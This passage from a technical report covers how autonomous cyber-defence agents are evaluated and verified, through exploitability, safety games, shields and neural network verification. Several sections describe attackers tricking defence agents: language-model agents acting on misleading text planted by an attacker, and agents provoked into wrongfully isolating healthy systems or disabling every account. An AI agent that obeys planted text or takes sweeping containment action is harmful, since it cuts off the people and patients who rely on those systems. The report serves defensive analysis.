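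A partial response might avoid much of the dilemma. The agent could block file transfers from all ward computers to the server while still letting staff read records. This would do little if the intruder already controlled the server. Otherwise, it would slow the spread while the agent searched the logs, and it would harm patients far less if the suspicion were wrong. OpenSec offers no such partial measure for a machine, so it can't test whether a model would propose one.

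A hospital would want its agent to give the same answer each time it is asked about the same incident. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of AI advice for police officers in the first hour after an attack, asked a DeepSeek model whether to shut a system down immediately in a suspected ransomware infection. The model's yes-or-no answers varied between rewordings of the same question. The researchers published five of the responses as an illustration, so the study does not show how often this happens. A hospital could test its own agent by describing one incident in twenty ways and counting how many times the agent would take the records system offline.

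## Performance against attackers who adapt

Wrecker follows fixed rules, but a capable intruder can study the defender and adapt. Suppliers sell the same product to many customers, so an attacker may be able to obtain a copy, practise against it and keep only the attack that works. A benchmark average shows how an agent copes with the attacks the benchmark's designers thought to include. The agent's worst result matters more when the attacker can choose which attack to use.

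*Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (Miles, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a British defence research programme that met this problem early. Its agents had overfitted to hard-coded attackers, learning those attackers' habits instead of learning to defend in general. One project responded by training the attackers too, though at that stage the attackers had only three kinds of action and the network had only ten machines.

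### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a firm is choosing between two agents, and intruders can use either a fast way in or a quiet one. The numbers are the damage the firm suffers per attack.

| | Fast attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 50 |
| Agent B | 40 | 30 |

Agent A looks much better than agent B in a test that uses only the fast attack. It also has the lower average damage over both attacks, 30 points against 35. But an intruder who knows that the firm runs agent A will choose the quiet attack and do 50 points of damage, whereas an intruder facing agent B can do at most 40.

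A best response is the strategy that does best against a particular opponent, so the quiet attack is the best response to agent A. A defender's exploitability is how much an attacker gains by switching from its current attack to the best one it can find against that defender. If intruders currently use the fast attack, agent A's exploitability is 50 − 10 = 40. Agent B's is zero because the fast attack is already the best one against it.

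An agent can have low exploitability and still defend badly. One that lost 90 points to either attack would also have an exploitability of zero, since the attacker would gain nothing by switching. A buyer therefore needs to see how many points the agent loses as well as its exploitability.

The firm can do better than either agent alone by picking one at random for each incident. If it uses agent A with probability *x*, the fast attack does 10*x* + 40(1 − *x*) points of damage on average and the quiet attack does 50*x* + 30(1 − *x*). At *x* = 0.2, both come to 34, so the intruder gains nothing by switching attacks. If the intruder uses the fast attack 40% of the time, both agents lose 34 on average, so the firm gains nothing by changing its mix of agents. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The drawback in practice is that the firm's response to an incident depends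 partly on a random draw.

### The double oracle procedure

The full table for a real network is too large to write out, because it needs a row or column for every complete policy. The double oracle procedure starts with a small table and adds a policy only when one side finds a better one. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, describe a three-step cycle: find the equilibrium among the policies known so far, train a best response for each side against the other's equilibrium mixture, and add any new policies to the table.

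In the example, the firm might start with agent A and know only about the fast attack. The attacker trains against agent A and finds the quiet attack. The firm then trains against the quiet attack and finds agent B. The table now has all four numbers, and the equilibrium is the 20/80 mixture. The procedure stops because neither side can improve on that equilibrium.

If every best response is exact, the procedure ends at an equilibrium of the whole game. On a realistic network, an exact best response is too hard to compute, so researchers train an approximate one by reinforcement learning. *CyGym* (2025) gives one reason for this, which is that a single action may apply to any subset of the devices. A network of 37 machines, the size of the Swedish range, has 2³⁷ subsets, or about 137 billion. Even so, researchers have used versions of the procedure in several simulated games, including one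 over stealthy takeovers in *PoolFlip* (2025).

### Exploitability in CAGE 2 and PrimAITE

Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied the double oracle procedure to learned defenders. "Empirical" here means the numbers in the payoff table come from running the agents against each other. They made two changes to the procedure. They let several learning methods propose responses, where the standard procedure uses one. They also added rewards for progress to speed up training, using potential-based shaping. In its usual version, each situation *s* has a value Φ(*s*), and a move from *s* to *s*′ earns an extra γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount on future rewards. An agent cannot gain extra reward by going round in circles, because the added rewards cancel, so the best strategy stays the same.

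The best-known figures from this line of work appear in *AI vs. AI*, a 2024 poster by Miles from the engineering firm Frazer-Nash. The defence company BAE Systems had used the procedure to produce a group of defenders whose weights came from the equilibrium.

| Simulator | How the attacker searched | Exploitability at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second CAGE challenge | Deep reinforcement learning | 39.52 | −12.50 |
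| PrimAITE | Genetic algorithm, which breeds new attacks from the more successful ones | 0.01938 | 0.0036 |

The fall in PrimAITE is 81%, and the attacker there could still find a slightly better attack at the end. The two simulators use different scoring, so the rows are not comparable.

Exploitability can't fall below zero when the best response is exact, because the attacker could always keep its present attack. A figure of −12.50 means that the best new attack found in training did 12.5 points worse than the attacks red already had. Miles reads any figure at or below zero as a sign that red found no better attack. The poster also calls the change a 132% reduction. The arithmetic is right, but below zero the number measures how badly the search went, so −12.50 doesn't indicate a safer defender than −2 does. The poster gives no margin of error and does not state how long the attackers trained.

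### How a weak search hides a weakness

If a search finds an attack, the defender is at least as exploitable as that attack shows, apart from measurement noise. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the defender is secure, because a longer or cleverer search might succeed.

Potteiger and colleagues tested the winning defender from the second CAGE challenge against different attackers, measuring the share of steps in which each attacker disrupted the operational server. The network, the defender and the attacker's abilities were the same in all these tests. Both scripted attackers scored 0. An attacker trained specifically against that defender, using the simulator's ordinary reward, scored 0.03. Another trained attacker, which also earned rewards for each stage of progress towards the server, scored 0.66. Without this last test, the defender would have appeared robust.

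The researchers repeated the comparison with a version of KEEP. In the original scenario, neither kind of training produced a successful attack. When they gave the attacker new abilities, the quality of the search mattered again.

| Attacker's abilities against KEEP | Ordinary reward | Rewards for progress |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 |
| Can also disrupt services | 0 | 0.43 |
| Can also break in with less chance of detection | 0.14 | 0.71 |
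| Both | 0.15 | 0.63 |

In the second row, the defender got a perfect result under the weaker search, although a better attacker could beat it 43% of the time. The attacker in the last row has both abilities and could ignore one of them, so it should do at least as well as the attacker in the third row. Its score is lower, probably because even the better search did not find the best attack.

Retraining KEEP against the attackers it had lost to raised its average score from −894.1 to −39.7 with both new abilities in play, and the attacker's success fell to zero. KEEP did a little worse against the scripted attackers, dropping from −14.9 to −21.2 against B-line. But the gains were measured against attackers that had trained against the old KEEP. The next step in the double oracle procedure is to train a fresh attacker against the retrained KEEP, and the reported results don't include that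 step. Even a completed procedure can miss an attack, so some researchers look for proofs that cover every attacker in a model.

### What the search costs

Training each new attacker takes a lot of computation. Potteiger and colleagues trained each one four times and kept the best result. Each run had 500 rounds of 25 episodes, with 100 steps per episode, for a total of 1.25 million steps.

Filling in the table can take even longer. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* that each entry requires many simulator runs, and that the number of entries grows with the square of the number of strategies. With 14 strategies a side, there are 196 pairings, which require 19,600 episodes at 100 each, the standard for a CAGE 4 score. If each episode took two hours on a range like the Swedish one, the total would be about four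 and a half years on a single copy of the range.

Lanier and colleagues run fewer simulations by simulating only the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the results of the rest with a trained model. They tested this on artificial games whose true equilibrium they could calculate, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. In one game, the method reached an exploitability of 0.024 with a third of the episodes that a full table needed. The full table reached 0.036, but the difference could be due to chance. In another game, about dividing soldiers between battlefields, the full table was clearly better, at 0.045 compared with 0.082.

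Saving work on the table does not remove the need to search for new attacks. Lanier and colleagues had no true equilibrium to compare with for the two cyber-defence simulators in their study, so they measured exploitability against a fixed pool of six or seven strategies per side. A low figure means that no attacker in the pool could gain much, but it does not account for attacks outside the pool.

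Shortcuts in training carry a similar risk. To handle networks of up to 20,000 devices, Lanier and Vorobeychik used a learned ranking to shortlist a few devices at each step. At its basic setting, their formula shortlists five devices out of 20,000. They prove that if using the shortlist loses at most ε of value at each step, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), where γ is again the discount on future rewards. At γ = 0.99 that limit is 100ε, so small losses can add up to a much weaker attacker, and an evaluator would then underestimate exploitability. The proof also assumes that the program can value each action exactly, which a trained program can't do.

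### Turning the defender against its owner

An attacker who adapts may be able to cause an outage without evading the agent, by getting it to cut off healthy systems. This is called attacker-induced containment.

A researcher has demonstrated this on a commercial product. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, a paper from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, showed Microsoft's automatic attack disruption disabling every account in an organisation's directory. These included the accounts of the domain administrators, who would normally restore everyone else's access. The demonstration shows that this outcome is possible, but not how often criminals attempt it or how many customers' settings would allow it.

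Evidence about language-model agents is less direct. Models in OpenSec's simulated incidents sometimes acted on misleading text that the attacker had planted. *OpenSec* (2026), which introduced the test, predicts that attackers will deliberately provoke wrongful containment in agents that act too readily. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), many security staff raised the manipulation of AI tools before being asked about it, and those who test defences by attacking them were most concerned about tools with powerful permissions. The interviews record practitioners' concerns, which may not match what attackers do.

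Exploitability tests can miss this kind of attack entirely. The ordinary attacker's reward that Potteiger and colleagues describe includes every defender penalty except the one for Restores, and their rewards for progress also leave it out. An attacker trained this way gets no reward for provoking a needless Restore, so training doesn't teach it to do so. To test for attacker-induced containment, designers have to reward the attacker for outages the defender causes.

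### Does this make an autonomous defender a liability?

A hypothetical example illustrates the argument that a defence agent can make a firm's worst case worse. Suppose the worst attack on a firm with no agent does 50 points of damage. With an agent, the same attack does 10, but an intruder who provokes the agent into disabling every account does 70. The agent improves the firm's result in every ordinary test but raises its worst case from 50 to 70. Miles accepts the argument's premise, noting that defence agents add a new "attack surface" to the network they protect.

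Supporters of autonomy reply that intruders could provoke defences long before there were agents. Anyone who can trigger the alert that starts a playbook can trigger its response. People can be provoked too. *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, written in 2004, describes a "Nuisance" adversary that keeps raising false alarms, perhaps so that administrators will switch the alarms off before the real attack. People can also overreact when no one is trying to deceive them. In a case that longform.social reposted from the trade publication CSO Online, Microsoft's software correctly contained an account after a phishing attack. Analysts did not realise that the restrictions spreading across the company's devices were automatic, so they mistook them for a widespread compromise and called in the security leadership.

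Slower defence also gives attackers more time. Microsoft says its software cut off an attack on one customer, QNET, 128 seconds after the first high-severity alert. Few organisations could get a person's approval that quickly at night.

Provocation is an old problem, as the reply argues, but it doesn't follow that the damage would be similar. A person disabling accounts one at a time would probably stop to ask questions before reaching the last administrator. A playbook might not stop, but the most damage it could do is known in advance. Only an agent's permissions dependably limit the damage it can do.

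The risk therefore depends largely on how much the agent can cut off by itself. Suppose the firm in the example caps the number of accounts the agent may disable without a person's confirmation, so that provoking it does only 20 points of damage. The cap also slows the agent in a genuine attack, which now does 25 points of damage instead of 10. The worst case is then 25, half of what the firm would risk with no agent. According to daily.dev, Microsoft advises customers to keep the feature on and adjust it for each group of devices. Microsoft has a commercial reason to discourage customers from switching it off, but the advice is sound if the adjustments limit how much an intruder could provoke the software into disabling.

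## Proving that a network can be defended

Failing to find an attack on a network doesn't prove that the network has no weaknesses. Formal verification can give stronger evidence. An analyst describes the system in a mathematical model and specifies exactly what it must or must not do. A computer then proves either that every possible behaviour of the model meets these requirements or that some behaviour does not.

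A proof covers every case in its model, whereas an agent that survives 1,000 simulated attacks may fail against the next one. But the proof holds only in the model, which contains only what its designers put in. It therefore can't turn up faults that nobody expected, as tests on real software can. In the Swedish range study, for example, some commands never ran.

Formal verification has a long history in computer security. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) attributes this partly to the way subtle details in a protocol's design can create unexpected weaknesses. Some tools check whether a network's firewall rules could ever let traffic from one machine reach another. Proving something about a defence also requires a model that includes an attacker and a defender who respond to each other.

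### A game with two machines

Suppose a firm has two machines, a database and a backup, and each is either clean or controlled by an attacker. The attacker and the defender take turns, and the attacker goes first. On each turn, the attacker can take over one clean machine or wait, and the defender can restore one machine or wait.

The firm could survive losing either machine, but not both, so it requires that the database and the backup are never lost at the same time. This requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what must never happen or must always hold.

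There are four combinations of machines and two possible turns, so the game has eight positions.

| Machines | Attacker's turn | Defender's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | Winning | Winning |
| Only the database lost | Losing | Winning |
| Only the backup lost | Losing | Winning |
| Both lost | Violates the specification | Violates the specification |

If one machine is already lost when the attacker's turn begins, the attacker can take the other, and the defender cannot prevent a violation. If it is the defender's turn, the defender can still restore the lost machine.

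Computer scientists call this a safety game. In general, two players move between positions, some of which are unsafe, and the defender wins if play never enters an unsafe one. To solve the game, a computer starts with the set of unsafe positions and repeatedly adds two kinds of position:

- those on the attacker's turn from which at least one move leads into the set;
- those on the defender's turn from which every move leads into the set.

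The computation stops when a round adds no positions to the set. The positions outside the set form the winning region, from which the defender can stay safe for ever, whatever the attacker does. In the example, this region has four positions.

The firm starts in a winning position, with both machines clean and the attacker to move, so the calculation proves that the firm can meet its specification. A mathematical proof that a model of a system meets its specification is called a certificate. If restoring a machine took two of the defender's turns, the attacker could take the other machine in between, and the firm would start in a losing position. The calculation would then prove that no defence can guarantee the specification, because in a finite game of this kind exactly one side has a winning strategy.

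A certificate shows that a safe defence exists, but an agent might not follow it. A shield is a table that lists, for each winning position, the actions that keep play inside the winning region. When only the database is lost, the agent has to restore it, because any other action lets the attacker take the backup. When both machines are clean, the agent can do anything. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to use a shield. The software can offer the agent only the permitted actions, or it can let the agent choose freely and replace any forbidden choice. Neither method requires checking the learned policy.

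### A network of five machines

*Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, June 2026) solves a safety game for a network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup. The attacker starts in control of the gateway and can spread only along six listed links. One link represents a forgotten remote-access setting and leads straight from the gateway to the workstation.

Each machine is clean, compromised (the attacker has access and the defender is unaware), detected (the defender knows the attacker has access), isolated by the defender, or destroyed (the attacker has taken it offline until the defender repairs it). On its turn, the defender can monitor, isolate, reconnect or repair one machine, or do nothing. The attacker can spread to a machine, destroy one that it holds, or do nothing. It can order at most two destructions in total.

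The specification has two parts. The database and the backup must never both be lost, where "lost" means compromised, detected or destroyed. At least three machines must also stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed. The number of positions is

5⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 150,000.

Five machines with five possible statuses each give 5⁵, or 3,125, combinations. The factor of 2 is for whose turn it is. The factor of 6 is for tracking the specification, with three values for whether neither, one or both of the critical machines are lost, times two for whether the number of active machines has fallen below three. The factor of 4 is for the number of destructions, which can be none, one, two or too many.

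Four of the six specification values record a violation, so 100,000 positions are unsafe before the calculation begins.

| Round | Positions added | Unsafe or losing so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100,000 |
| 1 | 19,238 | 119,238 |
| 2 | 6,392 | 125,630 |
| 3 | 256 | 125,886 |
| 4 | 384 | 126,270 |

The attacker can force a violation in three moves, counting both sides' moves, from any position added in round 3. After round 4 there is nothing left to add, and 23,730 positions remain. The starting position is among them, so the network can be defended.

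The winning region is 15.8% of all positions, but this is not the probability that a defence succeeds. The total includes positions that can never occur in play, such as one where a critical machine is recorded as lost although both critical machines are clean. The calculation also counts rare and common positions equally.

### What the specification permits

In an example game that Hsain and Almuhammadi work through, the attacker reaches the database and the defender isolates it. An isolated database is not counted as lost in the model, so the result is again that neither critical machine is lost, even though the people who need the database can no longer use it.

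The definitions allow a much worse case, and the shield would allow an agent to reach it. Suppose the attacker has used up its two destructions and holds the gateway, the web server and the workstation, while the defender has isolated the database and the backup. No machine is clean, and nobody can use the database or its backup. But compromised machines count as active, so three machines are active and neither critical machine is lost. The attacker can do nothing more, and the defender could stay in this position forever without violating the specification.

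The specification also lets the attacker hold the database indefinitely as long as the backup is safe. This may be acceptable to a firm that fears losing its records, but not to the people whose records the attacker is reading.

A stricter specification could fix both problems. Könighofer and colleagues point out that time limits can be safety properties too, so a hospital could require that its database is never isolated for more than ten turns in a row. The model would need a counter with about twelve values, which would make the model about twelve times as large. But somebody has to think of the requirement first, and people outside the organisation rarely help write the specification.

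### Five networks, one verdict

Hsain and Almuhammadi then changed the network, the attacker's limits or the specification, one at a time, and solved each new game. They also measured how well a defence works in practice by training an attacker and a defender against each other with reinforcement learning, while the shield kept the defender in the winning region. The last column below shows the average share of machines that were clean in the final 200 of 3,000 training episodes, over ten training runs. Isolated machines don't count as clean.

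| Version | Winning positions | Share of defender's actions that the shield allows | Machines clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| Unlimited destructions | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must stay active | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| Forgotten link removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five versions are defensible. The version with many more links and the version without the forgotten link differ by 548 winning positions out of 150,000, yet the defender kept 22.7% of machines clean in one (95% confidence interval 21.6% to 23.7%) and 80.7% in the other (79.4% to 82.1%).

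The proof doesn't reflect this difference because the specification doesn't set how many machines must be clean. In the two-machine game, for example, the firm meets its specification whether the attacker takes a machine on every turn or only on every tenth turn. If the defender always restores the machine at once, one machine is lost in half of the positions they pass through in the first case and in one in twenty in the second.

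In the five-machine network, extra links let the attacker spread faster, but it could eventually reach every machine without them. The links also don't affect what the defender can do. Removing the forgotten link changed the calculation slightly. The first two rounds added as many positions as before, but the last two added 512 instead of 640, so the link mattered only for attacks that need at least three moves to force a violation.

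The size of the winning region can also be misleading when the specification changes. Requiring only two active machines gave the largest winning region in the table, mainly because a weaker requirement is easier to meet. Removing the forgotten link kept more machines clean without weakening the requirement.

Hsain and Almuhammadi also solved 90 randomly generated networks under the original specification, and all of them were defensible. Because the verdict was positive in all 95 cases, it alone couldn't have helped anyone choose between these designs. The size of the winning region was more informative for the random networks, because it tended to shrink as the number of links grew.

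The figures for clean machines are test results, and a better-trained attacker might do more damage. Early in training, the defender kept over 75% of machines clean against the attacker with unlimited destructions, more than against the limited one. It did better against the limited attacker only after about 1,770 episodes. Until then, the unlimited attacker had wasted many of its moves on destructions, which never reduce the number of clean machines. Anyone who stopped training after 1,000 episodes might have concluded that removing the limit helped the defender. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that, regardless of training, restricting the attacker can never shrink the winning region.

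### What the defender can see

The calculation assumes that the defender always knows the status of every machine. This conflicts with the model's definition of "compromised", in which the defender is unaware of the attacker. The shield still looks up the true status, and the defender can isolate a compromised machine without detecting the intrusion first.

The rules treat compromised and detected machines identically. The attacker can spread from either and destroy either, and the specification counts both as lost, so monitoring a machine never helps the defender. Merging the two statuses would cut the model to 4⁵ × 2 × 6 × 4 = 49,152 positions without changing the result. The certificate proves that a defender who knows at once which machines the attacker holds can defend the network. On a real network, much of a defender's work is finding this out, because sensors miss many of an intruder's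 actions.

A defender who can win a game with full information may lose it when some information is hidden. Suppose the defender in the two-machine game learns that one machine is lost but not which one. Restoring the database is right if the database is the lost machine but loses the game if the other machine is, and no action is safe in both cases.

Researchers have extended shields to situations like this. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) tracks every state the agent might be in and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. This keeps the guarantee but can leave the agent with few options, or none, as in the example.

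It also takes much more computation. A model with *n* states has 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of states. That is 15 sets for the two machines and more than 10⁹⁴⁰ for the 3,125 combinations of statuses in the five-machine network, though most of the latter could never arise.

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce the work of computing a shield by splitting the model into overlapping pieces and computing a shield for each. For a maze with 401 states, computing a single shield ran out of time, while computing shields for the pieces took 27 minutes. Splitting also worked on their largest problem, with 49,235 states, where a single shield failed. The agent may take only actions that every piece's shield allows, so it can lose some safe options.

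The method doesn't require the probability of each event, but the model must include every possible event, or the guarantee can fail. The test problems were all small grid worlds, such as a maze and one in which a rover has to refuel, and none was a computer network.

Lanier and Vorobeychik instead model network defence as a game in which each side sees only its own observations and actions have uncertain results. This is much closer to a real intrusion, but they use the game to train strong policies, and the result does not prove that the network can be defended.

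### Alternating turns and certain outcomes

The model gives the defender one move after each of the attacker's. If the attacker in the two-machine game could move twice in a row, it would take both machines at once. Real attackers don't take turns with the defender, and Bates and colleagues' tests with a randomised order suggest that the order of moves can matter a great deal. An analyst could let the attacker make several moves per turn, but many networks might then be indefensible.

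The model also assumes that every action works. Suppose instead that restoring a machine fails 5% of the time. Each attack in the two-machine game then has a 5% chance of ending with both machines lost, and after 14 attacks the chance that this has happened is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%.

A proof that allows for every possible outcome would conclude that the firm has no safe defence at all, however rare the failures are.

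Probabilistic models avoid this by setting a limit on risk, usually over a fixed period. The firm might accept a 10% chance of losing both machines before the next audit. With a 5% failure rate, it could meet that limit if it expected no more than two attacks, since 1 − 0.95² is 9.75%. But it would have no guarantee that the loss never happens, and it would need to know the failure rate. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) proves strict limits on risk, but only where the relevant probabilities are known.

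An ordinary shield guarantees safety for every agent and never interferes with one that is already safe. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always do both once the specification tolerates some risk.

The two machines can illustrate their proof. Suppose the firm tolerates a 50% chance of losing data. An attack hits the database or the backup with equal probability, and the agent can respond thoroughly, which always works, or quickly, which always fails. An agent that responds quickly on only one machine, whichever machine it is, loses data half the time and stays within the limit. An agent that responds quickly on both always loses data. The shield must decide whether to allow a response without knowing how the agent would have handled an attack on the other machine. If it allows quick responses on both machines,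 it fails to stop the agent that always loses data, but if it blocks them on either, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit.

Because of this, common probabilistic shields give up the guarantee. They block an action only when it increases the risk by more than a set factor, so many small permitted risks can add up to more than the limit. Heck and colleagues also construct shields that do guarantee the limit and permit more actions as they process more records of past decisions, but these shields can need very large sets of records.

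### Five times as many positions with each machine

Hsain and Almuhammadi's calculation is almost instant on a laptop, but every added machine multiplies the number of positions by five. For a network as large as the 37-machine range that Nyberg and colleagues used, it would be

5³⁷ × 2 × 6 × 4 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁷.

A computer checking a billion positions per second would need about 110 billion years to go through them all once. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states. This model would have that many states with 11 machines.

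The usual remedy is abstraction, which replaces the model with a smaller one that omits some distinctions. Sometimes this can be done without affecting the result, as when compromised and detected machines are merged. But even with four statuses, 37 machines would give about 9 × 10²³ positions, so a useful abstraction has to discard much more.

In *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025) group servers by network zone and record only whether each zone contains a compromised server. With *K* servers in *V* zones, this reduces 2ᴷ states to 2ⱽ. To account for hidden information, they use the probability that each zone is compromised. In one example, the calculation without grouping became impractical beyond two servers. For the second CAGE challenge, which has more than 10⁴⁷ states, they kept only the attacker's location, its target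 and the arrangement of decoys. This left 427,500 combinations, and the resulting defence did about as well as the best earlier ones.

Grouping machines into zones can remove the distinction that the specification depends on. If the database and the backup are in the same zone, the smaller model records only that something in the zone is compromised, so losing one machine looks the same as losing both. An analyst will then find the network indefensible if any compromise in the zone counts as a violation, and will prove nothing useful if none does.

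Hammar and colleagues prove a limit on how far their estimate of the lowest achievable average cost can be from the true value. If the true costs of situations they group together differ by at most ε, the error is at most ε / (1 − α), where α is the weight on future costs. They don't claim to prove that something never happens, and a low average cost can still include an occasional disaster, which a "never" specification would rule out. The method also assumes that the attacker's strategy is fixed, whereas a safety game covers every strategy that the model allows.

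### Attacks that the model leaves out

All these methods are limited to the attacker moves listed in the model. In the five-machine game, the attacker can spread along six links and destroy two machines. It can't start from a second entry point, such as a phishing email to the workstation's user. Analysts could add that move, but only if they thought of it.

Whoever forgot the link when securing the network might also forget it when building the model. They would then analyse the version without the link, in which the defender keeps 80.7% of machines clean, while running the original network, where the figure is 53.9%. The certificate would happen to be right here, because both versions are defensible. But Könighofer and colleagues warn that, in general, a shield gives no protection against a danger that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

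Networks also change after the proof is complete, and a certificate may no longer apply if an administrator opens a new connection. Hammar and colleagues' method can adapt a defence to a changed test system in about 19 seconds, but only after somebody has updated the model.

Attacker-induced containment can't happen in the five-machine model either, because the defender always knows which machines are compromised. The attacker can't trick it into isolating a healthy one, so the certificate is no evidence that an agent would resist such a trick.

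The specification's requirement for three active machines could still limit the damage, because it bars the defender from isolating a third machine, whatever it infers about the attacker. A defender can track which machines it has isolated far more reliably than which ones an intruder controls. A proof about an agent's own actions therefore depends less on the accuracy of the model than a proof about what an attacker can achieve does.

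### A constraint solver in the decision loop

An earlier design checks actions as they come up instead of trying to solve the whole game. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) combines a learning defender with a constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once.

In the simulation, the agent monitors a network of devices, such as those in a power grid. It decides how many detectors to switch on and how suspicious a device has to look before the agent wipes and reinstalls it. Before each action, the solver checks whether the agent can carry it out within certain limits, including one on the detectors' expected energy use. If it can't, the network stays unchanged, and the agent receives a penalty and proposes another action. Other limits apply only after the action,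 and the agent receives a penalty if it has broken one.

This approach works on much larger networks than Hsain and Almuhammadi's. Dutta and colleagues simulated 100 and 200 devices, and the trained agent defeated the attacker in 99% of cases, removing it from every device before the attacker held half of them. Checking actions in advance also raised the agent's average reward by 17% to 70%, depending on the attacker and the network.

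The 99% is a test result against three kinds of simulated attacker, so it doesn't rule out a fourth kind that would win. The solver's checks are proofs, but each covers only one action, not what might follow from it. In the two-machine game, waiting while the database is lost breaks no rule at that moment. A solver that checked only the next position would allow it, and the attacker would then take the backup. A shield would forbid waiting, because it is built by working through every later move. Looking only one action ahead makes the solver fast enough for 200 devices, but it can't guarantee that the network will stay safe after that action.

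Dutta and colleagues' design can guarantee only the requirements that the solver checks beforehand, although they write that it guarantees all of them. The solver checks the limit on losses from wiping healthy devices afterwards, when the users of those devices have already suffered those losses. It can't check this limit exactly beforehand, because the agent must wipe a device to find out for certain whether it was compromised.

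## Verifying the agent and its actions

The solver that Dutta and colleagues added to their agent checks proposed actions but never examines the learned policy that proposes them. A proof about the policy would hold before anyone installed the agent and would cover everything the agent might do in the situations the proof describes. A check on an action happens while the agent is running and covers only that action, but it works even if nobody understands how the agent chose it.

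### Bounds on what a network can output

A learned policy is usually a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many simple units called neurons. Researchers mostly verify one kind of property, which is that the output stays within given bounds for every input in a given region. If *f* is the network, *X* the region and *Y* the set of acceptable outputs, the property is

*f*(*x*) ∈ *Y* for every *x* ∈ *X*.

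Take a policy with a single neuron that decides whether to isolate a machine. Its inputs are the strength of the alert, *a*, and the importance of the machine, *b*, both between 0 and 1. The neuron computes

*y* = max(0, 3*a* − 2*b*),

and the agent isolates the machine when *y* is above 1. The owner wants to be sure that the agent will never isolate an important machine, with *b* of at least 0.8, on an alert no stronger than 0.8. The output is largest when *a* is as high and *b* as low as the region allows, which gives 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.8. This is below 1, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the owner removes the limit on the alert, the maximum rises to 3 × 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 1.4 and the property fails. The calculation also produces a counterexample, an input that breaks the property (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0.8).

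Larger networks are harder to verify because bounds that are correct for each neuron can be very loose for the whole network. Suppose two neurons both output max(0, *x*), where *x* lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero. But a program that uses only the range of each neuron can bound the difference only between −1 and 1, so it can't prove that the difference stays below 0.3. If it splits the range of *x* into quarters, the neurons can differ by at most 0.25 within each quarter, which is enough for the proof. The number of cases grows quickly, though, and splitting each of ten inputs into four pieces makes over a million. The best tools therefore track how each neuron depends on the input, so that such terms cancel, and split only where the bounds are still too loose.

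### Network sizes within reach

Researchers compare these tools at an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a round in which seven tools were tested on 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool solves it by proving that the network has the property or by finding a counterexample. The networks varied widely in size.

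| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Controls a simulated drone | 275 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| MalBeWare | Classifies malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifies photographs | 138 million | About 150,000 |

ACAS Xu is most like a cyber-defence policy because it reads a few measurements and picks one of five actions. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample.

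In the larger 2026 round, the same tool settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems in the main part, or 94%, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points, with at most 100 for each of 24 problem sets, so it must have settled some problems in every set, including the one with a 138-million-parameter network. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

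The entrants chose the problems and the time limits, so the share of provable properties for a new network may differ from 94%. Most of the properties cover only a small region of inputs, such as slightly altered versions of one photograph. One set of problems, cersyve, requires a property to hold in every state that a controlled machine could be in, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. An owner would often want a cyber-defence policy to have this broader kind of property, for example that no combination of alerts about other machines makes it isolate the records server.

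The tools themselves make mistakes. In 2026, eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner made one such error and the fourth-placed tool made 94. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that another program can check.

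### No verified cyber-defence policy yet

There seems to be no published proof of this kind for a cyber-defence policy. The closest problem set in either round is the malware classifier, which doesn't choose a response.

KEEP, the CAGE 4 defender, samples its actions from a probability distribution, so it could still choose isolation even if a proof showed that isolation never has the highest probability. The proof would have to put an upper limit on the probability of isolation. Even a limit of 0.1% per step allows a 39% chance of at least one isolation in a 500-step episode, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39.

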